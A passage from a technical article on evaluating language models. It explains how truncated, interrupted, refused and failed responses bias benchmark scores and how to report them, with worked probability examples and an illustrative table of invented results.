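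The effect on a ranking can be large. In one task, *CaseScope* asks for a diagnosis ten times with the ten options in different positions, and counts the item as correct only if all ten answers are right. Qwen3.5-9B led the 28 open models on the teaching cases with 17.9%. Suppose that 34.7% of its responses on this task were unfinished, and that the benchmark had counted them as wrong. If they were spread at random, the model would have finished all ten versions of only 0.653^10, or 1.4%, of the items, and could not have scored higher than that. Unfinished responses probably cluster on certain items, which would make the loss smaller, but the model's lead may still depend on forced answers. An evaluator who forces answers should report the number for each model, and ideally the score with and without them.

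The procedure also requires control over the model's reasoning text. An evaluator has that with an open model on a private server, but usually not with a commercial model that hides its reasoning.

### Regenerating or resuming an interrupted answer

If a server fails partway through a reply, resending the request from scratch favours short replies, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper on a Chinese family of models, states that "it is mathematically incorrect to regenerate unfinished requests from scratch" (quoted by Grabowski in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*).

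Suppose a model answers a certain question with a short reply half the time and a long one half the time. The short reply takes one minute and the long one five, and in each minute there is a 10% chance that the server fails. The short reply finishes with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 0.9^5, or 0.59. If the evaluator starts again after every failure until a reply finishes, the share of short replies is

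(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.60

Short replies now make up 60% of the results instead of 50%. If 80% of the short replies and 50% of the long ones are right, the model's true score on this question is 65%, but the evaluator will measure 68%. If long replies were right more often than short ones, regenerating would lower the measured score instead.

Dropping the interrupted replies would also give 68%, because either way the evaluator sees only replies that happened to finish. Regenerating them fills in the missing results but leaves the error, and readers of the finished table can no longer tell that any replies were interrupted.

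Grabowski measured the effect on 100,000 short literary texts that a DeepSeek model wrote in response to one prompt. Most were haikus, which took 2.38 seconds on average, and 11,499 were chapters of novels, which took 11.52 seconds. He then simulated random interruptions, with the chance of failure given by

P(failure) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where t is the time the request takes and m is the average time between interruptions. With m at 31 seconds, about 10% of all requests failed, including roughly 7% of the haikus and 31% of the chapters. After he replaced each failed text with a new attempt, the average length fell from 73.5 to 59.4 words, and the number of chapters fell to 8,919.

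Retries introduce bias because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. If a model always gave the same reply to a question, retrying would eventually recover the reply that the server interrupted. Retries also introduce no bias when the failure is unrelated to the reply's length, as when an overloaded server rejects a request before the model starts.

Resuming an interrupted reply avoids the problem. The system saves the tokens generated so far and the model continues from the last one, so a long reply stays long and only arrives later. According to Grabowski, DeepSeek built its system to do this. An evaluator who can't resume can treat the interrupted reply as missing or regenerate it, but should report the number of retries in either case.

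The error is largest when an evaluator regenerates truncated replies under the same output limit. If the long replies in the example always exceed the limit, only short ones can finish, and the measured score rises to 80%. Raising the limit first allows the long replies to finish, as in the rerun that restored Best-of-N's lost questions. Regenerating only the truncated replies still favours short ones, so the evaluator has to resume those replies or rerun every question, including those whose replies finished the first time.

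### Recording why each reply ended

All of this depends on knowing which replies the limit cut off. In the original run of Pall's study, the limits ranged from 200 to 2,048 tokens, with no limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program saved neither stop reasons nor token counts, and it kept only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each reply. Of the 4,128 saved replies to three of the four types of question, 554 (13.4%) were exactly as long as the maximum the program saved. The saved text doesn't show whether the program shortened a complete reply or the token limit had already cut it off.

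As a check, Pall used a kind of common set, the 190 of 344 questions on which every model's saved reply was shorter than the maximum. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last on these, as it had on the full set. This rules out shortened text as the explanation for its rank, but not every effect of the token limits. The data contained at least 58 empty replies, which are shorter than any maximum, but a reply is also empty when hidden reasoning uses up all the tokens.

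A later run could not recover the original run's truncation rates either, because its stop reasons give the rates only for the new run. When Pall repeated the test with a limit of 512 tokens and full records, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer open to new users, and five other models had to run through a different service. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's score rose by 10.6 points, although its limit had fallen from 2,048 tokens to 512. The other ten models' scores changed by between −3.7 and +4.2 points.

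For each attempt, evaluators should record the full reply, the stop reason, the number of tokens (with reasoning counted separately if possible), the requested token limit, and the exact model and provider. They should keep the records of failed attempts even when a later one succeeds.

### A table for reporting the losses

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports its missing answers concisely. The study gave 240 versions of economics problems to 38 models five times each, for a total of 45,600 planned responses. It scored 45,402, while 133 remained truncated and 65 still had errors after retries. It did not count these 198 as wrong. The average accuracy was 52.5%, and would be 52.3% if all the missing responses were wrong or 52.7% if all were correct.

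These totals are enough for an average over all the models, but not for comparing them. Each model had 1,200 planned responses, so if all 198 losses came from one model, it would have lost 16.5% of its answers. The 133 truncated responses are those that remained after retries, so the limit may have cut off more replies at first.

A fuller report gives the counts for each model. The table below shows invented results for three models on 1,000 items, with one attempt per item and the same output limit. "Truncated" counts only replies that were cut off and contain no readable answer, and "failed" means that no response came back.

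| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items planned | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Responses returned | 990 | 1,000 | 995 |
| Truncated | 20 | 120 | 35 |
| Refused | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Failed | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Usable responses | 970 | 870 | 900 |
| Right answers | 679 | 660 | 570 |
| Answered-only score | 70.0% | 75.9% | 63.3% |
| Full-denominator score | 67.9% | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Common-set size | 800 | 800 | 800 |
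| Common-set score | 74.0% | 77.0% | 65.0% |
| Lowest and highest possible score | 67.9–70.9% | 66.0–79.0% | 57.0–67.0% |

Model A is ahead of Model C on these items whatever the missing answers would have been, because A's lowest possible score is above C's highest. B leads A on the items every model answered. But if truncated and refused replies count as failures and only failed requests count as unknown, B scores exactly 66.0% and A scores between 67.9% and 68.9%, so A is the better choice under this token limit. B's 120 truncated replies are the main reason to rerun the test with a higher limit.
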